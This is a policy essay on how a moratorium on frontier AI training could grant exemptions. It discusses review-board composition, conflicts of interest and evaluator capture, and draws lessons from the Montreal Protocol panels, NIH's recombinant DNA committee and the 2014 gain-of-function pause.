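Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The state could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would do the testing (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

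Thezvi supports the requirement but asks who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks any company that wanted to could game them. He also complains that Anthropic already wrote one document to comply with a California law while keeping its own separate policy. Reviewers could reduce this problem by demanding the risk documents that the applicant's own managers use. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill the company has supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). That is a reason to watch Anthropic's lobbying, but it doesn't make the proposal worse.

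Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more fundamentally to using safety cases to slow AI down. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

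This objection is strong against a general model above the cap, and regulators should probably refuse such applications without weighing the safety case. It is much weaker against the hospitals, which argue that their model is not capable enough to be dangerous. That claim is simpler, and test results can contradict it.

### How many wrong approvals to expect

Suppose reviewers receive ten dangerous applications a year and have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving each one. Over ten years, they would review 100 dangerous applications, and the chance that they mistakenly approve at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%.

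To keep the chance of approving at least one of 100 dangerous applications to 1%, the miss rate m has to satisfy 1 − (1 − m)^100 = 0.01, which gives m ≈ 0.01%. Reviewers could wrongly approve only about one dangerous application in 10,000.

Tests at checkpoints would help, but not enough. If they caught 80% of the dangerous models that the first review missed, the overall miss rate would fall to 1%, but the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten years would still be 63%. Independent reviews look more promising. Three reviews that each missed 5% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.0125% if their mistakes were unrelated, but reviewers who read the same file and use the same tests will tend to miss the same models.

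A regulator could not establish that it misses no more than 0.01% of dangerous applications. To be 95% confident, it would need to test its procedure on about 30,000 applications known to be dangerous and catch every one, and no such collection exists.

The regulator has more control over how many dangerous applications it receives. The table shows how many applications a year it could handle while keeping the chance of any wrong approval in ten years to about 1%.

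| Share of applications that are dangerous | 5% miss rate | 1% miss rate | 0.1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are somewhat strict, because a wrong approval doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. Somebody may still have to steal or misuse the model. A 5% miss rate would be impressive for a new field, but if one application in 100 were dangerous, the regulator could still consider only two applications a year, barely enough to justify setting up a board. To consider 50 a year at the same miss rate, no more than about one in 2,500 could be dangerous.

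The rules can reduce the share of dangerous applications by limiting who may apply. A regulator could accept only models trained from scratch on a narrow field, without general text, code or dangerous biological data, which would remove most of the dangerous cases before review. The hospitals' reports are text, so they would need a special category for narrow medical text, which the reviewers would have to define tightly enough to exclude the chatbot trained on medical journals.

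## Who sits on the technical review board

Deciding whether the hospitals' reports are narrow medical text takes several kinds of expertise. The board would need someone who has trained large models and can tell from the code whether the run will do what the applicants claim. It would also need a capability evaluator, who designs tests of what a model can do, and a security specialist who knows how people steal weights. A radiologist could judge whether finding about 700 more tumours per 100,000 patients justifies the larger model. A lawyer would check that the application fits its category and that the board's reasons would survive a challenge.

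Radiologists and lawyers with no ties to AI companies are easy to find, but most people with the other three skills learned them at a developer or at an organisation that relies on developers for access.

### A small field with plenty of money

In *Send Them In*, Leicht wants the US government to rely on outside evaluators, but he considers only METR close to being able to do the whole job. He thinks Apollo Research is moving toward that and that the rest have narrower remits. METR, a nonprofit, lists about two dozen technical staff, while the earlier estimate was that a full review of 200 applications a year would take 55 people.

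*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models. The developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside groups work for several developers, and some take money from the companies whose models they help evaluate. The study counted only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there are probably more.

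Money is no longer the main shortage for evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs its own tests, received $22.7 million in October from one donor, Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*. But an evaluator with one large donor depends on that donor, even if it is independent of the AI companies.

Qualified reviewers are hard to recruit. Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it has to compete with the AI laboratories for staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. That is one critic's impression, but few public agencies could pay half that salary.

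*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody yet certifies AI evaluators, so a recruiter could not ask candidates for a certificate. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how the market for evaluation develops. Illinois will require large developers to commission an outside audit every year from 2028, and a moratorium's board would be hiring from the same small pool of evaluators.

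### How the Montreal panel chooses its members

The Montreal Protocol's parties have argued for more than twenty years about who should sit on their expert bodies. Their current rules, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, date from 2012. The main panel has 18 to 22 members and each specialist committee about 20, with roughly half from developing countries. Only governments can nominate panel members, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its other members after consulting the governments concerned.

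Panel members may not be current representatives of a government, and they accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. But a member who wants another term needs the relevant government to renominate them, which weakens that independence towards the end of a term. Members serve as volunteers, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*. The panel publishes a list of the expertise it lacks so that governments know whom to nominate. A moratorium's board should publish a similar list, since states would otherwise tend to nominate whoever was available or owed a favour.

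Each year, members must disclose interests such as shares, patents, jobs, paid research and advice to governments, and they must report any material change within 30 days. Strong opinions, past jobs and the mere possibility of a future job do not count as conflicts of interest, but a pending job application does. Excluding past jobs would be too lenient for AI, because someone who left a laboratory last month may have friends there and hope to return. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

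If consultation and mediation fail, the panel can recuse a member from a particular topic by a three-quarters vote of the other members. On a panel of 20, that is 15 of the remaining 19, so five colleagues could block the recusal of a member with a conflict of interest. Dismissing the same member from the panel altogether takes only two-thirds, or 14 of 20 votes. A moratorium's board would do better to let an outside officer decide on recusals, because members have to go on working with each other.

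In 2004, the parties ordered a review of the methyl bromide committee's turnover, its disclosure forms and the expertise its members needed. Of the 39 members at the time, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat counted 11 who had served for ten years or more and only seven who had served for less than two. Members already had to leave all discussion of a nomination if they had helped to write it or had a financial or professional interest in the result. Later rules added four-year terms, but parties can renew them indefinitely.

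The current declarations show how hard it is to find an expert with no stake. Ian Porter, one co-chair, has led research on alternatives to methyl bromide, according to his declaration on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's website. The other, Marta Pizano, often consults for the agencies that help carry out the treaty (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*). A grower whose exemption depends on there being no alternative might worry about both. But people who have worked on alternatives are also the ones who know whether they work, and anyone can read the declarations and give their advice less weight accordingly.

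### Choosing, paying and voting

If states choose the members, each state will have someone it trusts on the board, but some of those people will be diplomats with a technical degree. A director would probably choose better experts, but might let the American and Chinese governments influence the choices if, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, the director needed their support for a second term.

Drawing members by lot from an approved roster makes it harder to pick a friendly panel. Suppose 10 of the 40 people on a roster would approve almost anything. A biased director who chose the members could fill all seven seats with them. If members were drawn at random, ignoring specialties, those 10 would have a majority on about 5% of panels. If approval took five of the seven votes, they could approve a run by themselves on only 0.6%. Random selection helps much less when a seat has only two or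 three qualified candidates, and it can't correct a roster that is biased as a whole.

Volunteers suit the methyl bromide committee because its work follows a yearly cycle, but AI applications would arrive all year. If seven members each spent five days on each of 50 applications, each would work 250 days a year, more than a full-time job. Spreading the same work over a roster of 40 would reduce that to about 44 days each. Full-time staff could run the tests and check the file, as in the earlier estimate of 60 working days per review, while part-time members with jobs elsewhere judge the results.

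The total is 95 working days per application. At Karpf's $400,000 a year, that would cost about $173,000, roughly a tenth of what the hospitals would pay for chip time. But the smaller plan of adapting an open model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP also needs an exemption, and its review would cost about as much as the training. A flat fee would therefore discourage small applicants, whose projects are the least concern under a moratorium.

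Who pays the reviewers matters as much as how much they are paid. Kalkar and colleagues note that before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another. They propose a compulsory fund instead, with a separate administrator who collects the fees, picks the evaluator and pays it. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund auditors and assign them neutrally. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions that address, among other things, pay contingent on results.

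If there were only one board, applicants could not choose a different reviewer, but a board funded entirely by fees would still have a reason to encourage applications. Funding it with dues from states avoids this, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a related case for publicly funded AI evaluation institutes that are legally insulated from the companies whose systems they evaluate. But governments can use dues to pressure the board, especially if two of them provide most of the money. Dues should probably cover the board's fixed costs, while applicants pay a sliding fee for each review, in advance and at the same rate whether the board approves or refuses.

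The board also needs a voting rule. The Montreal panel works by consensus, and its reports must include minority views. If seven reviewers each independently had a 90% chance of approving a harmless run, all seven would approve it only 48% of the time. At least five would approve it 97% of the time. A five-vote rule seems better, with signed dissents so that the council can see whether the radiologist or the security specialist objected.

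A refusal by the board should stop the run, subject to appeal, while an approval should only be a recommendation to the technical body, and either government can still block it. This gives the experts the power to refuse a run without letting them commit every state to an approval.

### The argument about capture

Regulatory capture happens when overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. People began actively debating this risk for AI evaluators in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

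Karpf argues that such evaluators would have to be paid either about as much as Anthropic's own staff, by funders who are deeply invested in the company, or much less, in which case he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books it audited until the fraud there came to light. He says bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

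METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and that its rules bar donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it makes significant use of the companies' models for free. Kalkar and colleagues think money is only part of the problem, because evaluators still depend on the goodwill of a few companies that can restrict access and set very short deadlines.

The laboratories reply that they have let in outside evaluators and want the law to require others to do the same. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and his proposals for legislation include them as well as outside audits. Thezvi also quotes him as saying that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, which concedes much of Karpf's argument. Thezvi welcomes the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI but says evaluators have had less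 access than employees, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

Leicht accepts that friendly relations make evaluators less adversarial, but thinks the danger is much greater while companies can choose whether to be evaluated. I find this persuasive up to a point, since under a moratorium the hospitals could not dismiss the board or train without its approval. Leicht expects some social capture to remain even when evaluation is mandatory, and suggests rotating evaluators and enlarging the field. He also warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that opponents will use evaluators' funding links and personal histories against them. He suggests that evaluators become more like ordinary businesses, with less attachment to a cause, but a business needs repeat customers, which brings back the problem with the rating agencies.

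Another objection, made in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, is that evaluators assume companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. One commenter replied that a law is easier to pass when evaluators already exist, since lawmakers then only have to make cooperation compulsory. A moratorium puts the burden of proof on the applicant from the start, so the objection has little force against a board unless the board starts giving applicants the benefit of the doubt, as the methyl bromide committee did.

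### Reviewers from rival powers

If an American drug company applies for an exemption and its code contains a training method that halves the computing needed, a Chinese reviewer who reads the code can't forget the method. The same is true of an American reviewer who reads a Chinese company's code. A secrecy oath might stop reviewers from copying documents, but once a reviewer has gone home, courts abroad can do little to punish a leak, particularly if the reviewer's own government asked for the information.

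Limiting what each reviewer sees is safer. Reviewers could read the code at the applicant's site without taking copies. A reviewer from a third country could read the sensitive parts and answer agreed questions for the other reviewers, such as whether the code uses any technique outside the whitelist. Both powers would then have to trust that reviewer, which is easier if each can reject a few names from the roster beforehand.

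The files also need protection from outsiders. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later that year attackers systematically probed its public systems (METR 2026). METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. A board that held training code from several countries would attract far more capable attackers.

The Montreal rules are a partial precedent for handling members who cannot disclose all their interests. Members may withhold an interest if disclosing it would harm national security, but they must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all related discussions and decisions. Although an AI board with this rule would lose some of its most useful members, because many of the best security specialists have done classified work, that is better than having reviewers whose interests nobody can check.

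### A board for the hospitals

The hospitals' application could go to seven people, drawn by lot within each specialty from a roster of 40. States would nominate candidates for the roster, and the technical body would publish the candidates' declarations. No member could come from the sponsoring state, and at most one each could come from the United States and China, whose governments already have a veto. Two capability evaluators would test the model separately and write down their findings before they met, which should make them less likely to miss the same thing. One member would be a layperson, as some members of the US committee on recombinant DNA were.

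The table puts an invented person in each seat and adds an awkward connection.

| Seat | Connection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Owns shares in a company that sells software for reading scans | Stands down |
| First capability evaluator | Employer gets free access to developers' models | Stays, with the connection declared |
| Second capability evaluator | Has publicly called for a ban on all large runs | Stays |
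| Security specialist | Did classified work that she can't describe | Stands down |
| Radiologist | Own hospital is preparing a similar application | Stands down |
| Lawyer | Is advising the sponsoring state on the moratorium | Stands down |
| Lay member | Has had cancer and wants the model built | Stays |

The engineer's case is the easiest to miss. The rule that Kalkar and colleagues endorse would exclude people who own shares in the company under review, and she owns none in the hospitals. But a refusal would keep a competitor off the market, so the rule should also cover shares in the applicant's rivals. The second evaluator and the lay member hold strong opposing opinions, and the Montreal rules call for balancing such members rather than excluding them.

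Four of the seven members would need replacements. There should be plenty of radiologists and lawyers, but perhaps not security specialists. If the roster had only three and each had a 50% chance of a conflict, none would be available for one application in eight. The board could then follow another Montreal rule and let recused members answer questions about the work. A recused specialist could explain how someone might steal the weights, and the other members would decide whether the hospitals had done enough to prevent it.

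## How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee handled exceptions

Real committees have had lay members like the one on the hospitals' invented board. In 1974 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms, for example by inserting a human gene into a bacterium. In 1976 NIH banned the experiments that looked most dangerous, and from 1978 its director could make exceptions on the committee's advice. Applicants for exceptions were in much the same position as the hospitals.

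### From a voluntary pause to a list of bans

In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks of the new technique. One fear was that a harmless laboratory bacterium might pick up a gene that made it highly infectious. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University, which in July 1974 asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. The committee also asked NIH to set up a body to write rules for the work, and NIH did so in October.

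In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). They recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions matched to the likely danger.

NIH issued its rules in June 1976. As Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains, scientists had to contain their organisms in two ways. They needed physical barriers, at four levels that ran from standard laboratory practice up to isolated maximum-containment facilities, and they had to use bacteria with little ability to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, NIH thought the damage would be too great if containment failed. It ruled out:

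- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain cancer viruses;
- copying the genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species;
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine less useful;
- releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment.

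Another rule limited experiments to 10 litres of fluid if they used DNA known to make harmful products. This was the only restriction on Singer's list with a built-in exception. The committee could waive it for particular experiments "of direct societal benefit" if the scientists used suitable equipment.

The bans allowed no exceptions, and the rules as a whole had no procedure for revision. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed revising within six months. He regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The rules hardly changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. Scientists particularly resented having to ask NIH before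 changing an ongoing project.

NIH revised the rules in December 1978, after 170 letters and a public hearing. The director could now make exceptions to all five bans. The legal standard required an approved experiment to comply with the guidelines and present "no significant risk to health or the environment". That standard is vague, but MIRI's draft gives no test for "safe" at all. Fredrickson suggested at the time that the committee might write more definite standards for exceptions. Those standards had still not appeared in 1985, according to *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington.

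### One exception, step by step

That ruling also contains the fullest account of a single request. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California at Berkeley had altered a bacterium that lives on crops and helps frost form. They wanted to apply the altered version to potatoes, tomatoes and beans in open fields, hoping that it would displace the natural one and not trigger frost. This required an exception to the ban on release.

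| Step | Procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The scientists write to NIH | 17 September 1982, for six sites |
| Public notice | NIH announces the request in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 30 days before the meeting | 22 September, 33 days before the meeting; nobody commented |
| Debate | The committee meets in open session, and members of the public may speak | 25 October; members asked about the number of sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall |
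| Vote | The committee makes a recommendation, which does not bind the director | 7 in favour, 5 against, 2 abstentions |
| Decision | The director applies the "no significant risk" standard and publishes the result | He postponed approval and suggested further consideration |
| Second attempt | The scientists resubmit | One site instead of six; the committee voted 19 to 0 on 11 April 1983, and NIH published the approval on 1 June |

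The whole process took 257 days. The hospitals' training run would take 34 days, so a first refusal followed by a better application could take far longer than the training itself. But the close vote in October was useful, because it led the applicants to shrink the experiment to a sixth of the sites.

### The lawsuit

In September 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued NIH. The lead plaintiff was the Foundation on Economic Trends, whose president, Jeremy Rifkin, was a persistent critic of genetic engineering. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, and the plaintiffs argued that NIH had not done so. On 18 May 1984 a district judge blocked the experiment, a week before it was due to begin. The order also barred NIH from approving any other release at institutions it funded.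 It did not cover experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily, because the judge doubted that the court had jurisdiction over them.

In 1985 the appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment. The most glaring gap in NIH's review concerned the spread of the bacteria beyond the field. In the environmental study of its 1976 rules, NIH had identified this danger and warned that stopping the experiments later "would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent". Yet the committee's minutes covered it in one sentence, which a reviewer had copied almost word for word from the applicants' proposal. The sentence said that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but that few would survive. Nobody had considered what those few might do. The judges stressed that NIH could not fix this by retitling its existing papers.

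The university complained that the plaintiffs had ignored the public notice and raised their objections only in court. The judges excused them because the case was important. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the outcome but thought that the foundation should have gone to NIH first, which would probably have produced a better record and might have avoided the lawsuit. He also feared that litigants would cripple a promising science with delays. His point about the record is fair, but a notice in an official gazette is easy to miss, and a lack of response is weak evidence that nobody objects.

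A moratorium's review board could make the same mistake even if its vote were unanimous. The obvious danger in the hospitals' application is that someone could copy the weights and train the model further on other data. If the board only repeated the hospitals' sentence about why that is unlikely, it would have no reasoning of its own to give a court or another government.

The appeals court lifted the wider ban on approvals because NIH could still study each experiment properly. But it told NIH to consider whether it also needed a general study, because many similar applications were coming.

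### Other requests and their outcomes

By 1985 NIH had granted three exceptions to its ban on releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, all for experiments at institutions it funded, according to the D.C. Circuit. Stanford got permission in August 1981 to test corn that stored protein better, and Cornell in April 1983 to test tomato and tobacco plants. Practical problems prevented both experiments, and the court stopped the third, at Berkeley, so none of the three had led to a release. There seems to be no comparable count of exceptions to NIH's other bans, or of refusals, whereas the amounts of methyl bromide that governments requested are public.

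At least one request to copy a toxin gene skipped a vote of the full committee. The drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet reported that a working group of consultants and committee members voted 6 to 0 to endorse a proposal to copy the diphtheria toxin gene, with stricter precautions than usual for that level of containment. The recommendation went directly to the NIH director, James Wyngaarden. A small group of specialists may well judge a toxin better than 25 people of mixed backgrounds, but the public loses the open debate. Conditions could also be relaxed after approval. In 1984, researchers at a military medical school asked to lower the containment for a toxin experiment that NIH had already approved.

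The 10-litre limit mattered most to industry, because a company can't supply patients from laboratory-scale batches. In January 1980 critics complained to the health secretary that companies were pressing hard for exemptions. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) reports that work on human insulin began before federal rules for large-scale production existed, and that the developers took steps to win acceptance for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's version in 1982, and Junod (2007), the agency's historian, calls it the world's first recombinant DNA drug. The case for human insulin was the strongest because diabetics needed it and bacteria could make it in quantity, so it fitted the words "direct societal benefit" very well. An AI moratorium's first exemptions will probably go to medicine for the same reason, and later applicants will cite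 them.

### How the rules came apart

Anyone could propose a change to the rules, and a proposal went through the same steps as a request for an exception. Someone who wanted permission for one experiment and someone who wanted to free a thousand therefore used the same procedure, before the same committee. Talbot, himself an NIH official, writes that NIH modified the rules about every three months after December 1978. The main changes up to 1982 all made them looser:

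| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least hazardous classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12; many scientists notify only a committee at their own institution |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
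| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with prior review for certain experiments |

The January 1980 change, which followed a divided committee vote, affected the most people because about 80% of all studies used K-12 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The July 1981 exemption began with a letter from representatives of the local committees, which would have had less work once it passed.

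In April 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning the rules for recombinant DNA research into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, but the committee then drafted revised rules that would have replaced the bans with warnings against copying toxin genes and spreading drug resistance. The working group's chair, Susan Gottesman, published an alternative that kept the rules binding on institutions with NIH money and required prior review for certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3.

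The D.C. Circuit called the 1982 revision of the rules on open-air release "largely semantic" because requests still went through the committee and the director. But the wording can matter, because describing an experiment as needing approval, rather than as banned, can make it seem that a refusal needs justifying instead of an exception. A similar change in wording could turn an AI moratorium into a licensing system without anyone voting to end the moratorium.

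There was evidence for most of the loosening. A workshop in 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous, and NIH paid for experiments to test the risks. Critics read some of the results differently, pointing out in 1980 that recombinant molecules had survived for four days in sewage and in the human gut. But most of the people who judged this evidence belonged to the profession that wanted the rules relaxed, and NIH both regulated the research and paid for it. The record therefore cannot show how much of the loosening came from evidence and how much from self-interest. The absence of known accidents suggests that the committee was at least right about K-12.

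Later exemptions were often small. In December 1997 the committee (RAC) voted 13 to 0 to exempt the purchase of genetically modified rodents for experiments at the lowest containment level, with amendments requested by a company and a biosafety association. NIH (1998) records the director's whole response as "I accept the RAC recommendations".

### Bringing in people who were not scientists

The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. At its own suggestion, it added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 voting members. At least six had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Fredrickson writes that the power to appoint members also moved from NIH's director to the cabinet secretary above him. Each institution's local committee had to include at least two outsiders who represented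 the surrounding community.

Lay members did not make the committee noticeably hostile to research. When Rifkin asked for a ban on transferring genes between species of mammals, it voted 22 to 0 against him and called opposition to a blanket ban "a moral imperative" (Pink Sheet). A board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an even clearer example. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month moratorium on higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA, but after more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

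A lay member could not spend 75 hours, or roughly two working weeks, on each of 50 AI applications a year. Laypeople would be more useful in judging classes of training runs, or how much risk an exemption may carry in general.

### The end of the approval role

By the early 1990s much of the committee's work concerned human gene transfer, in which doctors put new genes into patients. The FDA already had legal power over these trials, so a doctor needed approval from two federal bodies. In January 1993 the committee heard from NIH's director, an FDA official, a doctor and the husband of one of his patients, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1993). The 1994 guidelines included a faster review by NIH's director for single patients. An open vote after a month's notice works better for crop field trials than for dying patients, and a moratorium with medical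 exemptions would face similar appeals.

In March 1994 the committee voted to speed up review of some kinds of gene transfer and let NIH staff decide which proposals qualified. BioCentury's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee regulatory update* (1994) quotes a company president who expected this to shorten review considerably. In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval of human trials to the FDA. The NIH director revised the plan after receiving 71 written comments, and the committee recommended the final changes (NIH 1997).

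The committee continued with less power. NIH had once decided on studies of this kind itself, but the NIH (1998) guidelines instead required local approval and registration with NIH before the studies began. NIH (2019) removed the registration requirement too and changed the committee's role again.

Part of the original ban lasted much longer. Under the 1998 rules, the most sensitive experiments still needed 15 days of public notice, review by the committee and NIH's approval. Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, which covers a later version of the rules, still lists transferring drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally as an experiment that needs NIH's advance approval.

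### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of AI, invited the comparison with recombinant DNA by holding a conference at Asilomar and naming its AI principles after the place. Fredrickson had expected scientists to face uncertain risks again, and thought they should first respond with the same caution. Three features of the DNA case make it a poor guide to the steps after that first response.

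NIH's power over scientists came from its funding. Its rules bound every institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, even in experiments NIH did not pay for. Leading AI developers do not depend on government grants, so a moratorium would have to be enforced another way, either by law or by controlling the supply of chips. It would be easier to enforce on hospitals, since many rely on public money.

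Private companies followed the DNA rules voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote in either chamber. From 1980 a company could register experiments with NIH, which promised to protect its trade secrets. Companies had reasons besides goodwill to cooperate, since some cities and states made the rules compulsory and courts would probably use them to judge negligence. AI developers have similar reasons to keep promises about safety. But biotechnology companies lost little by following the rules, because NIH was relaxing them every few months. A developer that stopped training large models might lose its entire competitive position.

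The experiments were also small and numerous. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in ten years, with no demonstrated hazard. If n independent trials pass without harm, the highest plausible risk per trial, p, at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. For a million trials that is 3 in a million. For 500 exempt training runs over ten years it is 0.6%, or 300 times the 1 in 50,000 that the hospitals claim. Demonstrating their figure by experience alone would take 150,000 runs without harm, or 3,000 years at 50 a year. Clones are not fully independent trials, and most were too ordinary to test the worst fears, so the evidence on recombinant DNA is weaker than 3 in a million suggests, though still far stronger than any a moratorium could collect.

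Training runs below the cap could supply many more trials, but they are reassuring about larger runs only if danger does not grow with scale, and the cap exists because people think it does. Evidence about E. coli K-12 likewise revealed little about the risks of releasing bacteria into a field, so NIH exempted K-12 experiments but kept reviewing field releases. Biologists again faced the question of what counts as evidence of safety when the US government later paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

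The K-12 exemption is the most useful precedent for the hospitals. NIH paid scientists to look for dangers in a class of work instead of relying on experience alone to show that it was safe. A moratorium's technical body could similarly pay teams to try to turn a small scan-reading model into something harmful. If several teams failed, the parties would have a reason to widen the general authorisation for medical imaging. Such tests also need legal protection, since NIH had to defend one of its own risk experiments in court in 1978 against a plaintiff who wanted to stop it.

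## Exceptions under the US pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability, for example by altering a bird flu virus until it can spread between mammals. In October 2014 the US government stopped paying for some of these experiments. The pause allowed exceptions from its first day, whereas NIH's first bans on risky DNA work had allowed none for two and a half years.

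### An exceptions clause in a footnote

The pause followed years of argument over the research and two laboratory safety lapses in the summer of 2014. In 2012 two teams had published experiments that made a dangerous bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing them dead. A month later FDA researchers found vials of smallpox virus in a cold room, as GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports.

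On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. (MERS and SARS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Scientists could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous in either of these ways. The government planned to hold a public debate, write a permanent policy and end the pause in less than a year.

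A footnote in the pause policy let the head of a funding agency except research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". In November the U.S. Government (2014) explained the procedure in a question-and-answer sheet. A scientist first contacted the official who managed the grant or contract. Agency staff then decided whether the pause covered the experiment. If it did and they thought it might be urgent enough, they referred it to the agency's head, who had to make any exception in writing.

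The procedure had no deadline and no outside reviewer. The agency had to tell only the scientist the outcome, and it didn't have to publish its reasons. Staff could stop a request they thought was weak before it reached the agency's head.

### What happened to 21 projects

NIH first wrote to the scientists on 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final count was 21, according to Francis Collins, then NIH's director. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that ten of them received funding through case-by-case exemptions. Five of the ten involved flu and five involved MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), citing the New York Times. Seven of the ten exemptions came within about two months of the pause, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014), an NPR report.

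| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| MERS studies excepted by 18 December 2014 | 5 |
| Flu studies excepted by 18 December 2014 | 2 |
| Flu studies excepted later | 3 |
| Never excepted | 11 |

The MERS scientists wanted to adapt the virus to mice so they could test vaccines and drugs. They argued that their changes would probably make the virus more dangerous to mice, not to people. They convinced Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who said it was reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work.

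The studies' safety was a good reason to let them continue, but the test in the exceptions clause was urgency, not safety. The pause covered them only because its definition referred to "mammals", which includes mice. NIH used the clause to correct for a definition that was too broad, and it exempted all five studies at once, in effect granting a class exemption. NIH confirmed the decision to NPR by email, giving the number of studies but no reasons.

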